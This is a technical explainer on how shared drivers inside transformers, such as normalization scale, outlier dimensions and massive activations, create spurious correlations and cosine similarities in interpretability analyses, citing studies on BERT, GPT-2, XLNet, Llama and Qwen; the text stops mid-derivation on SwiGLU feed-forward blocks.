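# Hidden common causes inside neural networks: normalization, attention sinks, massive activations and position

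## How a common cause makes unrelated activations look related

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers often compare to study the network. They correlate two units, measure the angle between two vectors, or score the similarity of two layers. They tend to take high similarity as a sign that the two parts have related functions or carry related content.

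A strong correlation between two activations can be very misleading. Suppose a researcher records two activations in a language model over 100 tokens, the words and word fragments that a text is split into. On 99 of the tokens, the activations are unrelated, and each has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. On the first token, both jump to 100. Their correlation is about 0.99 over all 100 tokens but roughly zero without the first. Neither activation affects the other. The first token is a common cause, which is something that makes two or more quantities statistically dependent by influencing each of them. A researcher who takes the 0.99 as evidence of a direct relation, or of content that the activations share, has found a spurious dependency.

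Real networks contain several common causes of roughly this kind. Some are part of the architecture, such as a step that rescales every activation at a token by the same number, and others emerge in training. The important questions about each are how it arises, which analyses it has misled, how researchers noticed it, and how much of the distortion an adjustment removes. For some, researchers have shown that removing the cause changes a published result, but for others the distortion is so far only plausible.

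### What a transformer computes

Most of these mechanisms occur in transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer maps each token to a vector of several hundred to tens of thousands of coordinates, and each layer then adds its output to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream.

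Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Both read a normalized copy of the residual stream, compute something, and add the result back. In the notation of Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, where $H_i$ holds one row per token and $F_i$ is the $i$-th block,

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(H_i)) = H_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{Norm}(H_j)).$$

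Whatever a block adds stays in this sum until a later block cancels it, so a large value added early can appear in measurements at nearly every later layer.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block contains several heads, which run in parallel. From each token's normalized vector a head computes a query, a key and a value. It scores every pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the head's width. In models that predict the next token, a causal mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so that no token can look ahead. The softmax function then turns a token's scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into attention weights:

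$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so attending more to one token means attending less to the rest. The head averages the tokens' values with these weights and adds a projection of the result to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the heads in a layer are independent and that their outputs add up. But the heads all read the same stream, which is enough for their activity to rise and fall together.

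The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into intermediate values, typically three or four times as many, applies a non-linear function, and projects the result back to the original size. Researchers usually call the intermediate units neurons.

That leaves the normalization in front of every block. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to make training faster and more stable. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates,

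$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers, one of each per coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. (In practice programmers add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that subtracting the mean was dispensable, and proposed

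$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\odot g,\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2},$$

with $g$ again a learned vector. It performed about as well as LayerNorm in their tests and cut running time by 7% to 64%, and the Llama family of language models uses it. When the mean of $x$ is zero the two methods divide by the same number.

That number, $\sigma$ or RMS, is the normalization scale. Each token has one at each normalization step, and all its coordinates share it. For example, a vector of 16 coordinates, all equal to 1, has an RMS of 1, so RMSNorm (with $g$ at 1) leaves it unchanged. If the first coordinate rises to 7, the squares sum to 49 + 15 = 64, their average is 4, and the RMS is 2. The other fifteen coordinates then come out at 0.5, even though their inputs are still 1.

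Normalization also removes the length of the residual-stream vector and passes only its direction to the next block. If every coordinate doubles, so does the RMS, and the output stays the same. A researcher who measures the raw stream may therefore correlate lengths that the next block never receives.

### How researchers measure similarity

Pearson correlation compares two activations across many tokens. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ are their values at token $t$, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

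$$r = \frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity usually compares two whole vectors, for instance the residual-stream vectors of two tokens, across their coordinates:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

where $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. Apart from what the sum runs over, the only difference is the centering. Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two lists of numbers after subtracting each list's average.

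The cosine similarity of two vectors is a sum of one term per coordinate. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) use these terms to measure how much each coordinate contributes. Two vectors of 768 coordinates, the width of the models they studied, will have a cosine close to 0 if their entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1. Setting one coordinate to 100 in both vectors raises the cosine to about 0.93, because that coordinate adds 10,000 to the dot product and to each squared length, while the other 767 together add only about 767 to each squared length. Language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet do have a few outlier dimensions that dominate the cosine in this way.

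To compare whole layers, we first put the activations of a layer in a table $X$, with one row per input and one column per coordinate, and subtract each column's average. The first principal component is the direction along which the rows vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The variance along component $i$ is proportional to $\lambda_i$, the square of the $i$-th singular value of $X$.

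Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, then scores how similarly two layers or networks arrange the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, begin with the dot product between every pair of inputs, separately in each layer, and compare the two resulting tables. For centered activation tables $X$ and $Y$ the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

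where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables, and counts it among the most widely used measures of its kind. So it is a cosine once more, and large entries can swamp small ones here too.

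How badly? Kornblith and colleagues rewrite linear CKA in terms of principal components:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\,\langle u_i^X,u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}}.$$

The vector $u_i$ records where each input falls along component $i$, scaled to length 1, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is a dot product. CKA weights each match between components by the product of their variances. Suppose two layers share one component of variance 100, and each also has 99 components of variance 1 with no counterpart in the other layer. The shared component holds only about half of each layer's variance, but CKA is 10,000/10,099, or about 0.99.

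Kornblith and colleagues chose this weighting deliberately. They had found that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components, and they wanted an index that would register this. They also proved that any index that stays the same under every invertible linear transformation, and therefore ignores the scale of directions, cannot tell apart representations with at least as many independent coordinates as there are inputs. These are good reasons for the weighting if a large component reflects how the network arranges its inputs in general, but a single extreme input can also produce one.

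### Three ways to share a cause

The simplest common cause is a shared additive part. Let $X = S + A$ and $Y = S + B$, where $S$, $A$ and $B$ are independent and each has variance 1. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is the variance of $S$, which is 1, and $X$ and $Y$ each have variance 2, so their correlation is 0.5. If $S$ had nine times the variance of $A$ and of $B$, the correlation would be 0.9. Anything in the residual stream that contributes to two activations can act as $S$.

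Residualization can remove this correlation. The researcher regresses each activation on $S$ and keeps only what the regression fails to predict, which leaves $A$ and $B$, whose correlation is zero. This requires a good measurement of $S$. If the researcher has only a noisy record of $S$, with noise of variance 1, residualization lowers the correlation from 0.5 only to 1/3.

A shared gain, which multiplies activations instead of adding to them, can make independent activations correlated. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent, each with mean 2 and variance 1, and both are multiplied by the same $g$, which is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The average of $g$ is 2 and the average of $g^2$ is 5. The covariance of $gA$ and $gB$ is 5 × 2 × 2 − 4 × 4 = 4. Each product has variance 5 × 5 − 16 = 9, since the average of $A^2$ and of $B^2$ is 5. The correlation is therefore 4/9, or about 0.44. Dividing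 activations by the normalization scale $\sigma$ also applies a shared gain, $g = 1/\sigma$.

If $A$ and $B$ have a mean of zero, the signed activations are uncorrelated, but their magnitudes are correlated because both tend to be large when $g$ is 3. For normally distributed $A$ and $B$, the correlation between the magnitudes is about 0.26. Whether a shared gain shows up therefore depends on whether the researcher correlates signed activations or their magnitudes.

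The usual remedy, regressing out the gain, can therefore also fall short, and one has to divide by the gain instead. Regressing $gA$ on $g$ subtracts the predictable part, $2g$, and leaves $g(A-2)$, which is the zero-mean case. The raw values are no longer correlated, but their magnitudes still are.

In the opening example, one token in 100 has the value 100 in both activations, and the other values are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of each activation is 1 and the average product is 100, so the covariance is 100 − 1 = 99. Each variance is 100 + 0.99 − 1 = 99.99. The correlation is therefore 99/99.99, or about 0.99, and almost all of it comes from that one token. Replacing the values by their ranks before correlating them (Spearman's correlation) would give about 0.03 on average, because the extreme token then counts only as the highest of 100. Massive activations, which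 are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, can produce this pattern in real data.

### What to adjust for, and what to leave alone

The general idea goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, published in 1956. He held that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and the dependence disappears once that cause is taken into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of two actors who eat at the same restaurants. The food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on others, which makes 0.17 overall. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. On nights with bad food, the probability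 that both are ill is 0.64, which is the 0.8 × 0.8 that independence predicts.

The same entry adds two qualifications that also apply to networks. If there are two common causes, conditioning on one will generally leave a correlation due to the other. And if the cause takes many values, conditioning on just two groups of them, such as high and low, will not in general remove all of the correlation.

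Common causes are only one of the patterns that a third variable can form with two others. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, distinguish three:

- A common cause, X ← Z → Y, creates an association that is not an effect of X on Y. Conditioning on Z removes it.
- A mediator, X → Z → Y, carries the effect of X on to Y. Conditioning on Z removes an effect that is really there.
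- A collider, X → Z ← Y, is a common effect. It creates no association by itself, but conditioning on Z does.

The mediator problem is easy to run into in a transformer. If an early head writes something into the residual stream and a later head reads it, the stream carries a real effect from the early head to the later one. Regressing the stream out of both heads' activity may make them look unrelated.

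Colliders are less intuitive. Cinelli and colleagues give the example of birth weight. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies of low birth weight the reverse is true. A non-smoker's baby with low birth weight must have some other reason for it, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, and that reason may be more dangerous than smoking, so the reversal doesn't mean that smoking protects these babies. For a linear example, let $A$, $B$ and $E$ be independent with variance 1 and let $C = A + B + E$. The correlation of $A$ and $B$ is 0, but regressing both on $C$ creates a correlation of −0.5 between their residuals.

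The normalization scale is a common effect of the coordinates before the division and a common cause of the coordinates after it. Adjusting for the scale makes sense when a researcher compares normalized activations, but it can induce a negative relation between the magnitudes of raw ones. This relation would be tiny for any given pair among hundreds of coordinates of similar size, but it could be large if two coordinates supply most of the vector's length.

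Correlations alone cannot show which of these patterns holds. In the opening example, the correlation would be 0.99 whether the token drove both activations or one activation drove the other. To distinguish these cases, we can intervene by overwriting one activation at the first token with 0, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the other still reaches 100. Cinelli and colleagues define the average causal effect as the expected change in Y when an intervention raises X by one unit. Interventions are often expensive or impossible in medicine and economics, but they are easy in a neural network, and the results can be surprising. When Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not also dominate the model's predictions.

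Interventions can also make unrelated coordinates look linked. In the RMSNorm example, raising one coordinate from 1 to 7 halved the other fifteen. The effect is causal, but it runs through the shared scale and implies no specific link between any two coordinates. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that each component of a model affects almost every later one through this scale.

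A shared driver is not necessarily a defect. According to Sun and colleagues, massive activations act as implicit parameters of the model, so deleting them as noise would discard part of the computation. How widely a driver affects activations is a poor guide to how much it matters to the network. LayerNorm's scale affects nearly every activation in GPT-2, yet Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from every GPT-2 model by fine-tuning, with only a small rise in prediction error. The residual stream, by contrast, is essential, because a transformer's blocks have no other way to pass results to each other. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute the dominant artifact in correlations between attention heads to the residual stream, and they regress the stream's length out of each head's activity before comparing heads.

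## Outlier dimensions that dominate cosine similarity in BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet

In the last layer of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the vectors for almost any two words point in nearly the same direction. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, drew words at random from different sentences and averaged the cosine similarity of their vectors. The average would be 0 if the vectors pointed equally in all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in layer 12, the last. Google's BERT, which learns by filling in masked words, and ELMo, an older model that isn't a transformer, showed the same tendency less strongly. This is usually called anisotropy, and its measure throughout this section is the average cosine similarity of random pairs. Ethayarajh described the vectors as lying in a narrow cone, and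 thought the cone might be inherent to how such models take account of context.

The study's main question was how much a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. Ethayarajh measured each word's self-similarity, the average cosine between its vectors in different sentences, and subtracted the layer's average for random pairs of words because those were already so similar. The adjusted self-similarity tended to fall in higher layers. In GPT-2 it ended near zero, and words from the same sentence were also no more alike than random words. The upper layers seemed to give a word an almost entirely new vector in each context.

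### One coordinate supplies most of the cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel traced the cone to a few coordinates. They averaged each coordinate's term in the cosine over 500,000 pairs of tokens, so that the averages add up to the layer's anisotropy. They drew the pairs from 85,000 tokens of random Wikipedia articles, which they fed to the models 128 at a time. They tested BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and XLNet, which learns to predict tokens in shuffled orders. All four models have 768 coordinates, so an equal split would give each coordinate about 0.13% of the total.

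| Model and layer | Average cosine | Largest coordinate's share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

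Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector, had no such coordinate. Their average cosine similarity was below 0.15, and the largest share from any one coordinate was about a tenth.

XLNet's last layer shows how a single coordinate can do this. Coordinate 667 has a mean of 180, while the other 767 have a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose that every token had exactly 180 in coordinate 667, and that the other coordinates of different tokens were unrelated. Coordinate 667 would add 180² = 32,400 to the dot product of any two tokens and to each squared length. The rest would add only about 767 × 0.084² ≈ 5 to the dot product, and about 767 × (0.77² + 0.084²) ≈ 460 to each squared length. The expected cosine is then

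$$\frac{32{,}400+5}{32{,}400+460}\approx 0.99,$$

even though the two tokens have almost nothing else in common.

The measured average cosine similarity in that layer is lower, at 0.884, because coordinate 667 also varies widely between tokens. Under the same assumptions, two tokens with values of 180 and 20 in that coordinate would have a cosine similarity of about 0.68, and two tokens that both had a value of 20 would have one of about 0.47. The coordinate can therefore determine which pairs have high cosine similarity, as well as raise the average.

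A coordinate with a large constant value would raise every cosine but largely preserve the order of the pairs, so a researcher could still compare which words are closest to each other. To test whether the largest contributor also determines the differences between pairs, Timkey and van Schijndel recomputed the cosines of the same pairs without it and correlated the new values with the old. The squared correlation, r², is the share of the original variation that the other 767 coordinates can account for. It was 0.046 in layer 11 of BERT and 0.028 in layer 12 of XLNet, so cosine similarity in these layers is close to a measure of one coordinate. In GPT-2's last layer, r² was 0.819 after removing one coordinate and 0.232 after removing three. In the input layers of all three models, it was above 0.99.

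(Some of the published r² values look like copying errors. The figures for removing three and five coordinates agree to three decimals in every transformer layer, and the figures for Euclidean distance in RoBERTa and XLNet repeat those for cosine similarity exactly. The 0.046 for BERT has no such duplicate.)

### Why subtracting a baseline didn't help

Ethayarajh had seen the danger and adjusted for it, so it's worth working out why the adjustment failed. Let an outlier coordinate have the same value in every vector and supply a fraction $f$ of each vector's squared length. If the remaining coordinates of two vectors have cosine $c$, the cosine of the whole vectors is

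$$f + (1-f)\,c.$$

If $f = 0.98$, two random words with $c = 0$ have a cosine of 0.980, and two occurrences of the same word with $c = 0.6$ have a cosine of 0.992. Subtracting the random baseline leaves 0.012, which looks like almost no self-similarity, even though the cosine on the other coordinates is 0.6. Subtraction removes the offset $f$ but not the factor $1-f$, which shrinks differences 50-fold here. Also dividing by $1-f$ recovers the 0.6 in this simple case, but it isn't enough when the outlier varies between tokens.

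The outlier dimensions were a common cause that distorted Ethayarajh's published analysis. Timkey and van Schijndel reran two of its measures after deleting the five dimensions that contributed most to cosine similarity in each layer. The average cosine of random pairs was then at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Self-similarity was high in every layer, including the late layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where two occurrences of a word had seemed no more alike than two random words when the full vectors were used.

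### Repairs

There are gentler ways to correct for outlier dimensions than deleting coordinates. To compare remedies, Timkey and van Schijndel used 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. People had rated each pair for similarity or relatedness. Timkey and van Schijndel made one vector per word by averaging its vectors from 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, then checked how well the models' similarities matched the ratings.

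| Repair | What it does | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Standardization | Subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation | Best overall; improves on raw cosine everywhere except in BERT's early layers |
| All-but-the-top | Subtracts the mean vector and removes the top 7 principal components | Usually better, but still poor in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 |
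| Mean subtraction | Subtracts the mean vector only | Better in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Ranks | Replaces each value with its rank within the vector | Better in every layer of every model, though often less so than standardization or all-but-the-top |

Mean subtraction fails in those two last layers because the outliers there have a huge variance as well as a huge mean. Suppose XLNet's coordinate 667 had a standard deviation of 60. After we subtract its mean of 180, a typical token has a value of about +60 or −60 there. The square of that value is 3,600, while the squares of all the other coordinates sum to about 455. Two otherwise unrelated tokens would have a cosine of about 0.89 if they were on the same side of the mean and about −0.89 if they were on opposite sides. The average over random pairs would be near zero, so the layer would no longer count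 as anisotropic, but each cosine would still reflect little more than the sign of one coordinate.

Standardization avoids this by giving every coordinate a variance of 1. Replacing values with their ranks limits how much one coordinate can contribute. The largest of 768 values gets rank 768 however large it is, so its squared distance from the average rank is only about 0.4% of the total, or three times an equal share.

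Mu and Viswanath proposed all-but-the-top in 2018 for older word vectors. Its results depend heavily on how many components are removed. In RoBERTa, removing only the first gave better agreement than removing seven. In GPT-2's last layer, no number of removed components helped much.

Several earlier studies had found that similarity scores from the last layers agree poorly with human judgments, and some researchers inferred that these layers lose general knowledge of language as they specialise in the training task. After the repairs, scores from the late layers matched human judgments about as well as scores from the middle layers did, or better. The late layers therefore did contain information about word meaning, which raw cosine similarity had hidden.

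### Do the models need these dimensions?

Cosine similarity can be misleading because the coordinates that dominate it may have little effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel measured this effect by setting one coordinate to zero in one of the last four layers and averaging the change in the model's predicted probabilities over 10,000 predictions. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates account for 97% of the average cosine similarity, but zeroing any one of them barely changed the predictions. Zeroing XLNet's dominant coordinate also had little effect. In BERT, the mismatch between a coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was milder. A large coordinate can have little effect if the weights that multiply it are small, and cosine similarity ignores those weights.

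Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, seem to have found the opposite. They disabled coordinates 308 and 381 of BERT by zeroing 48 of its roughly 110 million parameters, and the model's loss on masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. Disabling outlier coordinates also raised the loss in RoBERTa, from 1.99 to 7.85, and in XLNet, from 5.2 to 8.4.

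Most of this conflict probably comes from the design of the experiments. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a coordinate in every layer at once, and in XLNet they chose the coordinates whose removal did the most damage, which may not be the ones that dominate cosine similarity. Disabling BERT's outliers in the last layer alone barely hurt performance, but the damage grew as they included more of the earlier layers, so an outlier can matter a great deal in earlier layers and very little in the last. BERT can also learn to work without its outliers. Disabling both before fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to one task) lowered scores by at most 2.9 points on any task they tried, while disabling them afterwards lowered scores by up to 44 points.

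### Where the outliers come from

BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet apply LayerNorm at the end of each layer, while GPT-2 and most later models apply it before each block. In the first group, LayerNorm's learned parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ therefore act directly on the layer's output. A large $\beta_i$ adds the same large value to dimension $i$ of every token, and a large $\gamma_i$ stretches the differences between tokens in that dimension. Kovaleva and colleagues found that in BERT both parameters are unusually large in the same few dimensions across layers, and that up to 95% of tokens have abnormal values there. On this account, the tokens are similar because the model applies the same few learned numbers to all of them. In GPT-2, the corresponding weights are in the output of the feed-forward block.

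Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, suggest that training produces the parameters behind outlier dimensions because word frequencies in text are skewed. They found that the size of BERT's coordinates 308 and 381 correlates with how often the token occurs in the training data, although the correlation varies a lot from layer to layer. If frequency does drive the size of these coordinates, two common words can have a high cosine similarity just because both are common.

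To test for a causal link, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting point and measured their accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

- The standard version put a separator token after every sentence. Its accuracy was 79.6%, and 66.9% without its most damaging outlier.
- In another version the separator was about ten times rarer. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 47.4% without the outlier.
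- In the last version they replaced many occurrences of common tokens with rare ones. Accuracy was 76.8%, and removing an outlier cost at most 2.4 points.

The last version supports the frequency explanation, but that model was also worse to begin with, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. The version with fewer separators is harder to reconcile with the frequency explanation, because its outlier became more damaging when a very frequent token became rarer. They suggest that the model relied more on this outlier because it had only one.

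Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in Wav2Vec, a speech model, and attributed this to its vocabulary of only a few dozen units. But *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports dimensions with exceptionally large values in wav2vec2, and an average cosine of 0.46 over 1,000 random pairs. Both can be right, because Puccetti and colleagues count a dimension as an outlier only if removing it also harms the model. Still, the wav2vec2 result makes word frequency unlikely to be the only source of large coordinates. Position also contributes. In all four models Timkey and van Schijndel studied, the outliers respond strongly to full stops, to the first token, or to both. The first token is also where many models develop massive activations.

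### The case for keeping them

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, object to treating outliers as noise. They fine-tuned eight models on five yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They then classified each input only by whether the coordinate with the highest variance was above or below a threshold. GPT-2's average score fell only from 81.9 to 79.7, but BERT's fell from 83.6 to 69.4 and RoBERTa's from 88.2 to 71.2. In BERT, however, a different outlier, the fifth largest, did almost as well as the full model on one task.

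These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Timkey and van Schijndel studied models before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may write the answer into a coordinate that was already large. Consistent with this, Rudman and colleagues found that GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions stay the same through fine-tuning. Their result still counts against standardizing by default. In a fine-tuned GPT-2, standardization would reduce the share of the comparison that comes from the answer-carrying coordinate to 1/768.

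### Outlier dimensions in newer models

Later models also have outlier dimensions, some of which favor frequent tokens in next-token prediction. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found 4 to 38 coordinates per model with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Zeroing them cut next-token prediction accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama 3 and from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen2.5, whereas zeroing equally many random coordinates changed it by at most 0.1 points. Zeroing the outlier dimensions barely reduced accuracy in OPT and Gemma 2.

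When Macocco and colleagues instead kept only the outliers, OLMo 2 predicted "the" in 21,532 of 50,000 contexts. They conclude that in five of the eight models the outliers work like a constant bonus for common words, which the other coordinates have to outweigh when a rarer word fits better. Puccetti and colleagues had found the opposite in BERT, which predicted common words more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues think differences in architecture and in the definition of an outlier may explain this.

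*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes that a large coordinate also lets a model control the scale of all the others through their shared RMS. The study found coordinates that are large across most tokens even in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model whose design prevents massive activations. Removing massive activations from a model therefore doesn't guarantee that its cosine similarities are reliable.

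*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 models. A single coordinate holds 41% of the variance in GPT-2, 15% in Qwen2.5-7B and 3% in Mistral-7B. In the nine models where the top coordinate held more than 1%, a rank-based measure matched human labels better than cosine did, by 0.053 in Spearman correlation. Removing the top ten principal components raised cosine's correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 and erased 87% of the best alternative's advantage over cosine, while removing ten random directions erased only 10%. In the other ten models, mostly ones trained specifically for comparing texts, no measure beat cosine by a useful margin, and removing the top components made cosine slightly worse.

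Parupudi's figures also show that a high average cosine doesn't reliably indicate that cosine similarity works poorly. E5-large, which is trained to compare texts, averages about 0.70 for random pairs, higher than Qwen2.5-7B's 0.57. But its top coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance, and cosine similarity works well for this model. Checking how the variance is spread over coordinates is just as easy and more informative.

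The error can also make similar things look different. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared twelve models by the cosine similarities between emotion vectors within each model. The base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated with the other eleven at only 0.17 to 0.25, including 0.19 with its instruction-tuned version. Its vectors pointed in such similar directions that the differences between their cosine similarities were mostly noise, and the paper warns that concluding Gemma represents emotions in its own way would be a measurement error.

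## How massive activations form in Llama and Qwen models

An outlier dimension is large at most tokens. A massive activation is usually far larger, but it occurs at only a few tokens, and in some models only at the first token. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues examined 25 language models, from GPT-2 to LLaMA3-70B, and found that massive activations are widespread. They count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer.

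### Where the values sit, and what happens without them

In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per token, massive activations occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first period or newline. In one example, the four massive activations had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median magnitude was 0.2. LLaMA2-13B has them in coordinates 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token, whatever that token is. Mixtral-8x7B has them at the first token, at delimiters, and at words such as "and" and "of". In LLaMA2-70B they can exceed 15,000. Fine-tuning a model for chat mostly does not move them.

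The coordinates that carry massive activations are different from outlier dimensions. By one common criterion, a coordinate is an outlier dimension if its magnitude exceeds 6 on at least 6% of tokens in at least a quarter of the layers. Ten coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B meet this criterion, and none of them carries massive activations.

To test whether massive activations matter, Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the network run as usual. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing these four values raised perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) from 5.47 to infinity. Average accuracy on five multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks fell from 69.0% to 36.8%, which is no better than guessing. Zeroing four values of median size did no harm. When the researchers instead set the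 massive activations to their averages over 100 texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.9%.

The model therefore needs these values, but they don't have to vary with the text. They act like a bias term, the vector $b$ in a linear layer $Wx+b$ that is the same for every input $x$. In LLaMA2-7B the two largest values average 2,557 and −1,507. Their standard deviations across texts are 141 and 83, about 5.5% of the size of each average, and the second test shows that the model doesn't need even this variation. But a researcher who correlates activations across the tokens of a text will find enormous variance in these two coordinates, because the constant is present at one or two tokens and absent from all the others.

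### Early blocks write the values and late blocks cancel them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (a different Sun) traced how massive activations arise in seven Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, one or two early blocks add the massive values to the residual stream. One or more late blocks then add values of similar size and opposite sign, returning the stream to its normal range. The table shows where these blocks are in five of the models.

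| Model | Layers | Values appear in layer | Values cancelled in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

The massive activations persist through the middle blocks of the network because the residual stream is a running sum. These blocks also add to the affected coordinates, but their contributions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the values already there.

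Normalization then makes the tokens that carry these values, called spike tokens in the study, nearly identical to each other. If the first token in Llama 2 7B has the two average values above, their squares sum to about 8.8 million. If the other 4,094 coordinates all had a magnitude of 1, they would add less than 0.05% to that. The RMS is about 46, so RMSNorm (ignoring its learned scale) turns the two large values into 55 and −32.5, and turns a coordinate of 1 into 0.02. Almost nothing then distinguishes this token from another spike token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the cosine similarities between spike tokens in Llama 2 7B varied before the early block and were close to 1 after it. If a researcher took a high cosine between the first word of a text and its first period to mean that the two have related content, that dependency would be spurious.

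### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

The massive values come mainly from feed-forward blocks. In Llama and Qwen these blocks use a design called SwiGLU, in which every neuron multiplies two numbers. Let $h$ be a token's normalized vector. Neuron $i$ has two weight vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h)$. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)=x/(1+e^{-x})$ is close to $x$ when $x$ is large and positive, and close to 0 when $x$ is large and negative. The block adds up the neurons' results with a weight $w_{ki}$ for each coordinate $k$ and neuron $i$:

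$$F_k(h)=\sum_i w_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h).$$

At the spike tokens of Llama 2 7B, SiLU changes its inputs only a little. If we replace it with $x$, the output becomes quadratic in $h$:

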